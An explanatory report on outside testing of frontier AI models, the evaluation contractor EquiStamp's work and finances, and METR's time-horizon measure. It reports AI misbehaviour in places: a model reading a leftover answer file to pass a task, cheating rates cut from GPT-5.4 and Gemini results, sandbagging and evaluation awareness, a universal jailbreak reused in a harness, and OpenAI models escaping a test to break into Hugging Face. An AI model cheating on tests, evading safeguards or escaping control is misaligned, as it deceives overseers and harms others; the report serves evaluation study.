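# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI models: how contractors such as EquiStamp test capabilities and failure modes

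## What outside evaluators of AI models do

Third-party evaluation is the testing or review of an AI model by an organisation other than its developer. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad range of tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can lose frontier status as better ones appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build frontier models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), all three provide for outside testing in their safety frameworks, with hedges such as "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible".

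Developers test their own models at length before release and know them better than anyone else does. But they also want to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on in-house safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. They add that even without such pressure, people who work closely together tend to share blind spots.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence about a model would help malicious actors if published, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An outside evaluator can instead review the confidential material and publish a reasoned conclusion. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both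 government bodies, found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Nobody knows how many problems those tests missed.

### Why a developer brings in outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation as the three purposes of outside assessment. The Forum is an industry body whose member firms develop frontier models, so this list gives the customer's view.

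In confirmation, an outside evaluator checks work that the developer has already done. The evaluator may rerun the developer's tests, examine their design, or assess whether the results support the claim that the model is safe. For example, a reviewer might ask whether a biology test covers the steps that hold back a would-be weapon maker or only general knowledge of microbes. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that someone who reads a test's design will not see errors that arise only when the test runs.

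In robustness work, outside evaluators design their own tests of a safety claim or attack the model's safeguards as a criminal might. A conclusion is stronger if two teams reach it using different methods. The results depend heavily on who does the work, and few people know both a dangerous field and how to test models.

Supplementation is closer to ordinary consulting. For example, a developer without enough virologists might hire some to design a test for internal use. This may well improve the developer's judgement, but it gives the public little independent evidence, because the developer still decides what to conclude. The Frontier Model Forum holds that, for all three purposes, outside work complements internal testing rather than replaces it.

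### Who does what

Outside evaluators need access to a model, which its developer controls. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a field in which developers choose who may examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are versions saved before release. Testers in cybersecurity and biology also received versions with fewer safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about whether it could have fulfilled it. Several organisations could read the model's reasoning traces, the intermediate text it produces before answering.

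The evaluator decides what to measure, designs the test, interprets the result and puts its name to the report. It may be a nonprofit such as METR, which tests how well models work on their own over long tasks, a security company such as Irregular, or a government institute. The evaluator may use a contractor, a firm that builds, staffs or runs evaluations for a client. Contractors write tasks, recruit people to attempt them, run the model and read the records of what it did. EquiStamp, the subject of the next section, is one such contractor. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting when one organisation lacks the range of expertise a job needs. Subcontracting means that the quality of a published number can depend on people the reader has never heard of. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, sometimes omit even the evaluator's name.

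Governments test models themselves and can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack. They can also hire evaluators and set the rules for everyone else. Brundage and colleagues favour a system in which private organisations do most of the auditing under public oversight, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and partly to avoid giving a single institution all the power over AI oversight.

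### One task from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can fix faulty software without help. The task below is invented, but its parts are typical.

A contractor writes the specification. A shop runs a program every night to add up the day's orders, and since a recent change the totals have come out wrong. The model must find the fault and repair the program. The contractor then builds the environment, an isolated computer that holds the program, a month of orders and a small database. Last comes a scoring script. When the model stops work, the script runs the repaired program on orders that were not in the environment and compares the totals with the correct ones. The attempt passes or fails. (Many tasks have no single correct output. For those, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using a second language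 model as the grader, with marking instructions from experts and a check against human scores.)

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, keeps a record of earlier steps and starts the next turn, repeating this until the model finishes or uses up its budget. Inspect, an open-source framework started by the UK institute, supplies many of the parts ready-made.

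Before running the scored attempts, evaluators spend days or weeks on elicitation, trying to get the model's best performance. They rewrite the instructions, add tools and adjust settings. They should do this on practice tasks and keep the scored ones aside, as the AI Security Institute does, because tuning the set-up on the scored tasks will inflate the results.

Meanwhile the contractor hires four software engineers to attempt the same repair on the same computer. Three succeed, with a median time of two and a half hours. This human baseline depends on easily overlooked choices. The AI Security Institute lists several: whether people may use the internet, how long they have, whether they have a reason to try hard, and how expert they are. Engineers who had written the shop's program would easily beat these times.

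The model makes 20 attempts, since it may take a different path each time. It passes 13, or 65%. Then someone reads the transcripts, the step-by-step records of the attempts. In two of the passes, the model had found a file of correct totals that the contractor left on the computer by mistake, and had written a program that just printed them. In one of the failures, the database had crashed, so no repair was possible. The evaluator discards the crashed attempt, counts the two cheats as failures, and reports 11 successes in 19, or 58%. If it had also discarded the cheats, the result would have been 11 in 17, or 65% again. Either rule is defensible, so the evaluator has to state in the report which one it used.

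Even with 19 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 36% to 77%, and it accounts only for chance variation between attempts at this one task. To measure how well a model repairs software in general, evaluators combine many tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set with a scoring rule.

Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. The AI Security Institute therefore designs and reviews its tests, and drafts the form of the report, before the model arrives. Writing down in advance how to analyse the results also gives an evaluator less room to adjust the analysis to fit them.

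### What a test result can support

The shop task could support several claims, and each needs its own set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about capability, about safeguards and about how models compare.

A model's capability is the best it can do with a favourable set-up. To measure it, the evaluator should use the strongest harness and the largest budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a capable user would plausibly have, because with less the model may fail tasks it could otherwise do. OpenAI cites the UK institute's work on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so a score from such a test is a lower bound, and it is wrong to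 report it as the model's limit.

To compare two models, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget the same, usually with a shared harness. This makes the difference between the scores easier to trust, but each score may be a worse estimate of what the model can do. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier steps to keep the relevant ones available, so a shared harness without that feature would have understated its ability.

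To test a claim about safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitors that should stop misuse, evaluators have to act like the attacker the developer has in mind. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its specialists found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across all the malicious cyber requests in the test. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the pattern at every turn. If they had only typed in forbidden questions one at a time, they could have claimed little more than that the safeguards resist casual misuse.

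Evaluators can also test a model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI explicitly leaves propensity out of its guidance and says that it needs more work, although Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators increasingly test for it. In the shop task, the evaluator could leave an administrator's password in plain view, tell the model not to use it, and count how often the model uses it anyway. Hard elicitation would defeat the purpose, because pushing the model towards the password would show only that it can be pushed into using it. The evaluator needs to know how often the behaviour occurs in realistic conditions, and has to decide which conditions are realistic. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes propensity harder to measure, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves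 elsewhere.

### When the model fails and when the test fails

If the model uses the forbidden password in attempt after attempt, that is a failure mode, a recurring way in which the model goes wrong, and the evaluator should report it to the developer. A scoring script that accepts only totals rounded to two decimal places, when the instructions never mention rounding, would fail sound repairs. This is a validity problem, because the score no longer measures what the evaluator says it measures, and the remedy is to fix the test.

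Evaluators spend much of their time reading transcripts because a score alone may not show whether it was distorted by a problem with the test or by the model's own behaviour. Contamination, the presence of tasks or answers in the model's training data or within its reach during the test, can inflate a score without any misbehaviour by the model. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, lowers a score and is itself a failure mode. Cheating, also called reward hacking, is also a failure mode and distorts the measurement of the model's skill. METR, which measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can be expected to finish would take a human, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the successes that came from cheating.

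### From testing models to working inside companies

Outside testing of this kind is recent. OpenAI has given evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and the UK institute began building its testing team that November. Brundage and colleagues estimated that by December 2025 the specialised organisations probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with early access often saw only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it.

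Events in 2026 strengthened that argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. That summer, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Charnock and colleagues call embedded assessment. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators that have full editorial control and are not owned by the companies they examine. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work under these terms. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named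 Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access was much narrower than promised.

Lawmakers have started to require some of this work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues report that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The same few hundred specialists cannot meet all of that demand, which leaves room for firms that supply tasks and people and run the tests.

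## EquiStamp: a company that builds and runs evaluations for others

EquiStamp is a small American company that builds, staffs and runs evaluations for other organisations. Chris Canal, a software developer, started it in late 2023 to learn more about what AI models can do and how they fail, according to the web page for *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal*, a muckrAIkers podcast interview from January 2025. Canal is chief executive, and his co-founder Daniel O'Connell is chief technology officer.

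EquiStamp's early publicity presented it as an evaluator in its own right. In *Understanding AI World Models w/ Chris Canal*, a forum post that shares its title with a podcast episode, the podcast's co-host Jacob Haimes introduced the company as a third-party evaluator of frontier models. On another podcast, Crazy Wisdom, Canal argued that companies have an incentive to inflate the results when they test their own models. EquiStamp instead wrote custom tests that compared a model with a human baseline, so that a client could decide whether to use the model. Canal added that the firm turned down work it found exploitative, such as AI companions that take advantage of one-sided attachment.

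By April 2026 the firm was describing its job more modestly. On its website, *Research Operations for AI Safety*, EquiStamp said that researchers do the research and it does "the grunt work". It had gone from evaluator to contractor, though the roles overlapped for a while, since the firm was already working for METR at the time of the podcasts.

### Services and workers

EquiStamp mainly builds and runs evaluations, benchmarks and human baselines, mostly in Inspect. It also sells data annotation, in which people label material according to agreed rules, and adversarial testing, in which one team attacks a system while another defends it. Research groups can also outsource administration to EquiStamp, including hiring and grant management, or hire technical staff by the task. The firm offers flexible payment terms and help with fundraising too, which is surprising given its own finances (described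 below).

A small core team runs the company. Regular contributors and a wider pool of specialists do most of the work, taking tasks when they are available and setting their own schedules. A common framework makes this easier. Someone who has built tasks in Inspect for one client already knows how to define a task, connect a model to its tools and write the scoring for the next. In a 2025 request for funding, EquiStamp claimed that its engineers move between projects at almost no cost. That is probably optimistic, because each new client also brings a different subject, security rules and people to satisfy, but the company does save on training.

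### The projects it lists

Most of what is publicly known about EquiStamp's clients comes from EquiStamp. In the funding request, EquiStamp listed the following work:

- For METR, it helped develop HCAST, a set of software tasks with human completion times, and RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts at AI research engineering. It also listed a project called Uplift.
- For the UK AI Security Institute, it moved several benchmarks to new software and fixed bugs in Inspect.
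- For Daniel Kang's lab at the University of Illinois, it worked on CVE-Bench, a test of whether models can break into web applications.

EquiStamp has also worked for the UK institute and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, on test environments for AI control. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

Two outside accounts of EquiStamp's work may both rest on what the company says about itself. Haimes wrote that EquiStamp provided the human baselines for RE-Bench, but he was introducing a podcast guest and may just have been repeating what the guest told him. A listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a jobs site, names METR, Redwood Research and the UK institute as clients, but it carries a notice that an AI wrote the text, apparently from EquiStamp's own page, so it is not independent evidence.

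*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann et al., 2025) does not mention EquiStamp in its affiliations or acknowledgements. Four of the sixteen authors list no affiliation, so some of them may have worked through the firm, but the paper does not make this clear. However, EquiStamp included Kang among the seven references it gave to funders, which would be reckless if the work had never happened.

The best outside confirmation concerns Europe. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI named EquiStamp as its subcontractor for evaluation engineering on a European Commission contract. (EquiStamp's funding request describes a different consortium, with EquiStamp itself as lead applicant.)

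### Why evaluators rent their engineers

EquiStamp says an evaluation project takes dozens of specialised engineers, who need training and supervision for two to five months. After that, they usually have no work until the next evaluation.

Suppose an evaluator runs one project a year, which needs 24 engineers for four months. If it keeps all 24 on staff, it pays them for eight months a year when they have no work. If it employs only eight, nobody is idle, but the project takes the whole year, and by then the developer will have released newer models. If it recruits 24 people for each project and lets them go afterwards, it spends the first weeks of every project teaching them the tools.

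For CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of skilled work to set up and exploit each of 40 known software flaws, or between 200 and 960 hours in total. Eight engineers working full-time could finish that part of the work in three weeks at most. Human baselines also need many skilled people for a few hours or days each.

A contractor with three clients like the one above can keep the same 24 engineers busy all year if the clients need them at different times. But those needs may overlap, because evaluators have to work around model launches and regulators' deadlines. Several launches close together would bring all three clients to the contractor in the same month. Demand is also growing as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

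Paying people by the task protects EquiStamp from some of this risk, because it does not have to pay contributors while they wait for work. The contributors bear that cost instead. The best of them will have other offers and may be busy when the next project starts. Relying on a flexible pool of labour is therefore somewhat at odds with offering the trained, ready-to-deploy team that EquiStamp advertises to clients.

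### The gap between paying workers and getting paid

EquiStamp pays its workers weekly, but its clients generally pay 30 days after receiving an invoice, and the European Commission pays every six months. The firm has to cover wages from its own cash in the meantime. At the time of the funding request, it had $192,000 saved from client revenue. EquiStamp said this limited its payroll to $192,000 a month and that it was declining projects as a result.

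If clients pay *d* months after the firm has paid for the work, the firm has to cover *d* months of pay from its working capital. With working capital *W*, it can therefore sustain payments of at most *W*/*d* per month. The table shows this limit for the cash EquiStamp had and for the cash it would have with the $400,000 it was asking for.

| Delay before clients pay | Monthly pay supported by $192,000 | Monthly pay supported by $592,000 |
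|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $192,000 | $592,000 |
| 2 months | $96,000 | $296,000 |
| 3 months | $64,000 | about $197,000 |
| 6 months | $32,000 | about $99,000 |

EquiStamp's figure of $192,000 a month holds only if every client pays after one month. If they all took six months to pay, as the Commission did, the limit would be $32,000 a month. Assuming an engineer costs $8,000 a month (EquiStamp does not give its rates), the firm could afford 24 engineers with a one-month delay, enough for one of the projects it describes, but only four with a six-month delay. The extra $400,000 would raise that to twelve, still fewer than the dozens such a project needs.

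In practice the limit may be lower. If EquiStamp invoices a client at the end of January and is paid 30 days later, the money arrives around the start of March, after the firm has paid its workers for both January and February. This ties up two months of pay and lowers the limit to $96,000. A late payment would lower it further. EquiStamp acknowledged in its request that it might be unable to pay its contractors if it took on more work than its capital could cover.

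EquiStamp described itself as profitable, but a profitable firm can still run out of cash because it is growing. Profits build up working capital slowly. If the firm paid out $192,000 a month and kept a profit of 10% on top, again an assumed figure, it would save $19,200 a month and need almost 21 months to accumulate another $400,000. When clients use the flexible payment terms on its website to pay later, they also use up cash that could have paid for another client's engineers.

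Clients could ease the problem by paying in stages. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends paying evaluators at agreed milestones, such as when they finish collecting data or hand over their evidence. The proposal aims to protect independence, and it rules out any payment that depends on a favourable result or rises with the number of failures found. On a six-month contract, payment every two months instead of at the end would also let an evaluator cover three times the monthly payroll with the same capital.

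### A refused loan and a $400,000 investment

EquiStamp had reliable clients but was paid slowly, a situation in which a business would normally borrow. It applied for a loan backed by the Small Business Administration, the US agency that guarantees loans to small firms, but did not get it. EquiStamp said this was because a new rule required borrowers to be wholly American-owned, and O'Connell is a British citizen. Canal added that most private banks had begun to apply the same rule, but he offered no evidence beyond the firm's own experience.

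In autumn 2025 EquiStamp asked for $400,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. One commenter objected that the request was "essentially a business loan disguised as a grant". Canal replied that the company did need a loan, and would have preferred one to giving up some control, but could not get one. The commenter then withdrew the criticism.

The objection was reasonable, and the form of the deal partly addresses it. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, explained that the money would be invested through a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity. Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares to other investors. EquiStamp's SAFE has a cap of $8 million, the highest company value at which the investment can convert into shares. At that value, $400,000 buys roughly 5% of the company, before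 new investors dilute the stake. If the company is worth less at conversion, the same money buys a larger share. If the company never sells shares or finds a buyer, the investor may get nothing back.

The investor is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Any proceeds go back to the fund, which can use them for other projects. According to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, the fund has given about $4.6 million to 46 projects on the site since 2024. That is an average of $100,000 each, a quarter of what EquiStamp requested.

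The firm probably received the full amount. Longterm Wiki, a database that uses a language model to check its entries, records $400,000 for the project, dated 29 October 2025. The check matched the amount to its source but could not confirm the date. This entry is the only direct evidence of the sum invested, because Austin Chen's comment approving the project gave only the cap. EquiStamp also had an application pending with Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, for between $200,000 and $1.3 million.

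### For-profit company or public benefit corporation?

EquiStamp called itself a for-profit Delaware C corporation in the funding request and a public benefit corporation on its website a few months later. A company can be both, because "C corporation" is a tax category. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) describes a public benefit corporation as a Delaware corporate form that allows a firm to pursue social objectives alongside profit. EquiStamp may have had that form all along or adopted it after the request; neither document gives a date.

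Delaware law requires EquiStamp's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. EquiStamp overstates this duty on its website, where it claims that the law obliges it to choose AI alignment whenever the good of alignment conflicts with profit. Only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance these interests, so a client who thought that EquiStamp had put profit first would have to rely on its contract.

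Being a public benefit corporation may still help a company raise money. Chen and Mezzanotti found that those in Delaware attract venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations, partly because some investors also have social aims.

### What outsiders can check

Neither the funding request nor the website's description of the business gives EquiStamp's revenue, headcount or pay rates. If the firm paid out the full $192,000 allowed by its cash limit every month, a rough guess at its wage bill is $2.3 million a year. The true figure was probably lower, because some clients took longer than 30 days to pay.

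It is also unclear which models EquiStamp has tested. muckrAIkers states that the firm evaluates new models from developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic", without naming a model or saying who commissioned the work. METR most likely commissioned it, because the same sentence introduces EquiStamp as METR's contractor and the funding request lists neither developer as a client. If so, EquiStamp's staff may have run tests whose results appeared under METR's name.

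The most important gap is that EquiStamp promises consistent and reliable data on its website but does not explain how it ensures this. It would help to know how many people try a task before a model is tested on it, how the company checks that people recording human baselines are not secretly using AI, and what stops a contributor from building a private test for one client and then taking a job with the developer whose model will be tested on it. EquiStamp may have good answers, and clients such as METR may run their own checks.

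The firm emphasises its contributors' motivation, assuring clients that they care about alignment and want projects to work, not just to get paid. That probably makes them more careful. But Canal objected to developers grading themselves because the party doing the work knows more about it than the party relying on it, and the same is true of a contractor and its client. Well-motivated people also make mistakes, such as leaving answer files on test machines or writing scoring scripts that reject correct answers.

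Two other firms do similar work in a way that is easier to trace. Gray Swan, an AI security company, writes its own benchmarks, runs new models on them and publishes the results under its own name, so anyone who doubts a number knows whom to ask. By late November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, each with a description of the method. One benchmark measures how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

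Labelbox, a data-labelling company, works behind the scenes as EquiStamp does. *GIM* (2026), a paper about a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, describes in one paragraph of an appendix what Labelbox did for a study with human participants. Labelbox recruited people to the researchers' specification, checked their credentials, obtained their consent and paid them. The researchers approved each person before assigning any work, and scored the answers themselves with the same procedure they used for the AI models. EquiStamp's work often extends to the test's tasks and the software that runs them, so a similar paragraph from its clients would be even more useful to their readers.

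## METR's time-horizon tests: capability measured in human working time

A benchmark score of 60% means little without knowing how hard the tasks are. METR, one of EquiStamp's clients, therefore expresses difficulty as human working time. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then works out the task length at which a given model has a 50% chance of success, and calls this the model's 50% time horizon.

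Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates from time to time.

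### Where the tasks come from

Most of METR's longer tasks belong to HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which EquiStamp says it helped develop. EquiStamp's founders, Canal and O'Connell, are among the 22 authors whom Kwa and colleagues list for the HCAST paper, which supports the claim but does not show which tasks or human attempts the firm supplied.

HCAST has 189 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its human baselines consist of 563 attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours. One of the shortest tasks, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, takes a person about a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules worked out from examples, takes just under an hour. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

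Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, 97 of them from HCAST and the rest from two other sets. Seven are open-ended AI research engineering problems from RE-Bench, such as restoring a language model whose internal table of word representations is out of order. People get eight hours on each problem and try to score as high as they can. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the passing score may be a little high. The other 66 tasks take a person seconds, for example picking the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote them to measure early models such as GPT-2, which could not do longer tasks.

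### Timing the people

METR calls the people it times baseliners. For HCAST and RE-Bench, they are outside contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR tries to match tasks to their skills. They work in the same computer environment as the model and earn bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

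To stop baseliners from secretly using AI, METR records their screens and audio, reviews the recordings by hand, and discards attempts in which someone used a forbidden AI tool.

METR then averages the successful times with the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. If two people finish a task in one hour and a third takes eight, the ordinary mean is 3 hours 20 minutes, but the geometric mean is 2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8). Completion times tend to differ by multiples, with a few very long ones, so one slow person can badly distort an ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean better predicts whether models succeed.

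### From success rates to a horizon

A model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

METR estimates two numbers, *h* and *β*, separately for each model. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

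odds of success = (*h* / *t*)ᵝ

When a task is *h* long, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1.

To fit the curve, METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. HCAST contains families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. To keep any large family from dominating the fit, METR gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

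Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, makes a convenient example. In late 2025 METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two figures are enough to recover the slope. At 27 minutes the odds are 4 to 1, so (289/27)ᵝ = 4, and therefore

*β* = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

For a one-hour task, *h*/*t* is 289/60, or about 4.8. Raising that to the power 0.585 gives odds of 2.5 to 1, which is a 71% chance of success. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

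| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The decline is slow, with each doubling of task length multiplying the odds of failure by only about 1.5. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied the method to other benchmarks, excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models, because human time then predicted success too weakly for a horizon to be meaningful. Opus 4.5 is above that threshold, but human time is still only a rough guide to what it can do.

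A slow decline also means that the horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 99% reliability, or odds of 99 to 1, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, which is not a credible figure. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, no model could reach 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but this is a guess because it has not measured them.

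A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that a model passes half of all two-hour tasks every time, or that it passes every such task half the time. METR found something in between for GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would therefore help with some failures but waste money on others.

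### How much the result depends on the choice of tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours 8 minutes. To calculate such an interval, METR draws a random sample of its task families, allowing repeats, then samples the tasks within those families and the attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

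The interval shows how much the estimate might change if METR had picked other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for errors in the human times, and it assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. The upper end was so high because the set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to estimate precisely the task length at which a strong model's success rate drops below 50%.

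METR addressed this in January 2026 by expanding its test set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take humans eight hours or more. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring script had errors or a model could easily game the score. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, both doing slightly better with Vivaria.

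With the new task set, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The models were the same, so nearly all of this came from the change of tasks and from chance. The horizons of leading models since 2023 had doubled every 165 days under the old set and every 131 days under the new one. METR acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

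The analysis can also move the numbers. METR (2026) reported in March that its software had been penalising steep curves by mistake, which made every model's curve a little too flat. Fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. (The slope of 0.585 comes from figures with this mistake in them, so the true one is probably somewhat steeper.)

A stranger problem is that failing very easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR counted all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the horizon fell to 9 hours. A steep logistic curve gives failure on a very short task almost no probability, so a few such failures force the fit towards a flatter curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon rose as expected with the same change, nearly doubling to over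 2 hours.

A handful of tasks can have an even larger effect. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, where the model did far better than Opus 4.5. Training on those tasks could produce the same pattern, so METR asked Anthropic whether it had done so. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's preferred explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench.

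Comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. If METR's tasks are easy for their length, every model's estimated horizon is too long, so the errors partly cancel in a comparison. For the same reason, two models with overlapping confidence intervals may still differ in ability.

### Errors in the human times

METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who complete it. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and on the longest tasks often fewer than half did. Suppose six people try a task, two finish in five hours, and four give up after seven. METR rates it as a five-hour task, although a typical person would need longer or never finish. Hard tasks therefore look shorter than they are, which makes models look less capable.

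Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for doing it anyway. Estimating how a person's chance of success on each task grows with time would take far more attempts than METR could pay for. Many of the failures also had causes that do not apply to models: people got bored, lacked the expertise for that task, or stopped early because the bonuses METR had designed let them earn more on the next one.

As a check, Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners, counting their failures as they would a model's. The result was about an hour and a half, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this artificially low, which is fair given how many people gave up. Even so, a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model is as good as a person with two hours.

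When nobody has attempted or finished a task, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take a person. This was a minor issue in the original set, where it affected 21 tasks. In the larger set, it affects 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the best models. METR compared earlier estimates with the times people later recorded and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 12 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 36. A single person's time is not much better, with 80% within a factor of three.

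Random error of this kind tends to inflate the horizons, because the tasks with the longest estimated times are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, and models that pass them get too much credit. METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. The other correction was to add more random error to the times, measure how much the horizon grew, and extrapolate back to zero error. This suggested a reduction of 25–40% for Opus 4.6, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Neither correction deals with the failed human attempts, which bias the horizons downward. The horizons could therefore be too high or too low overall, though METR's other checks also mostly lowered the 50% horizons of recent models.

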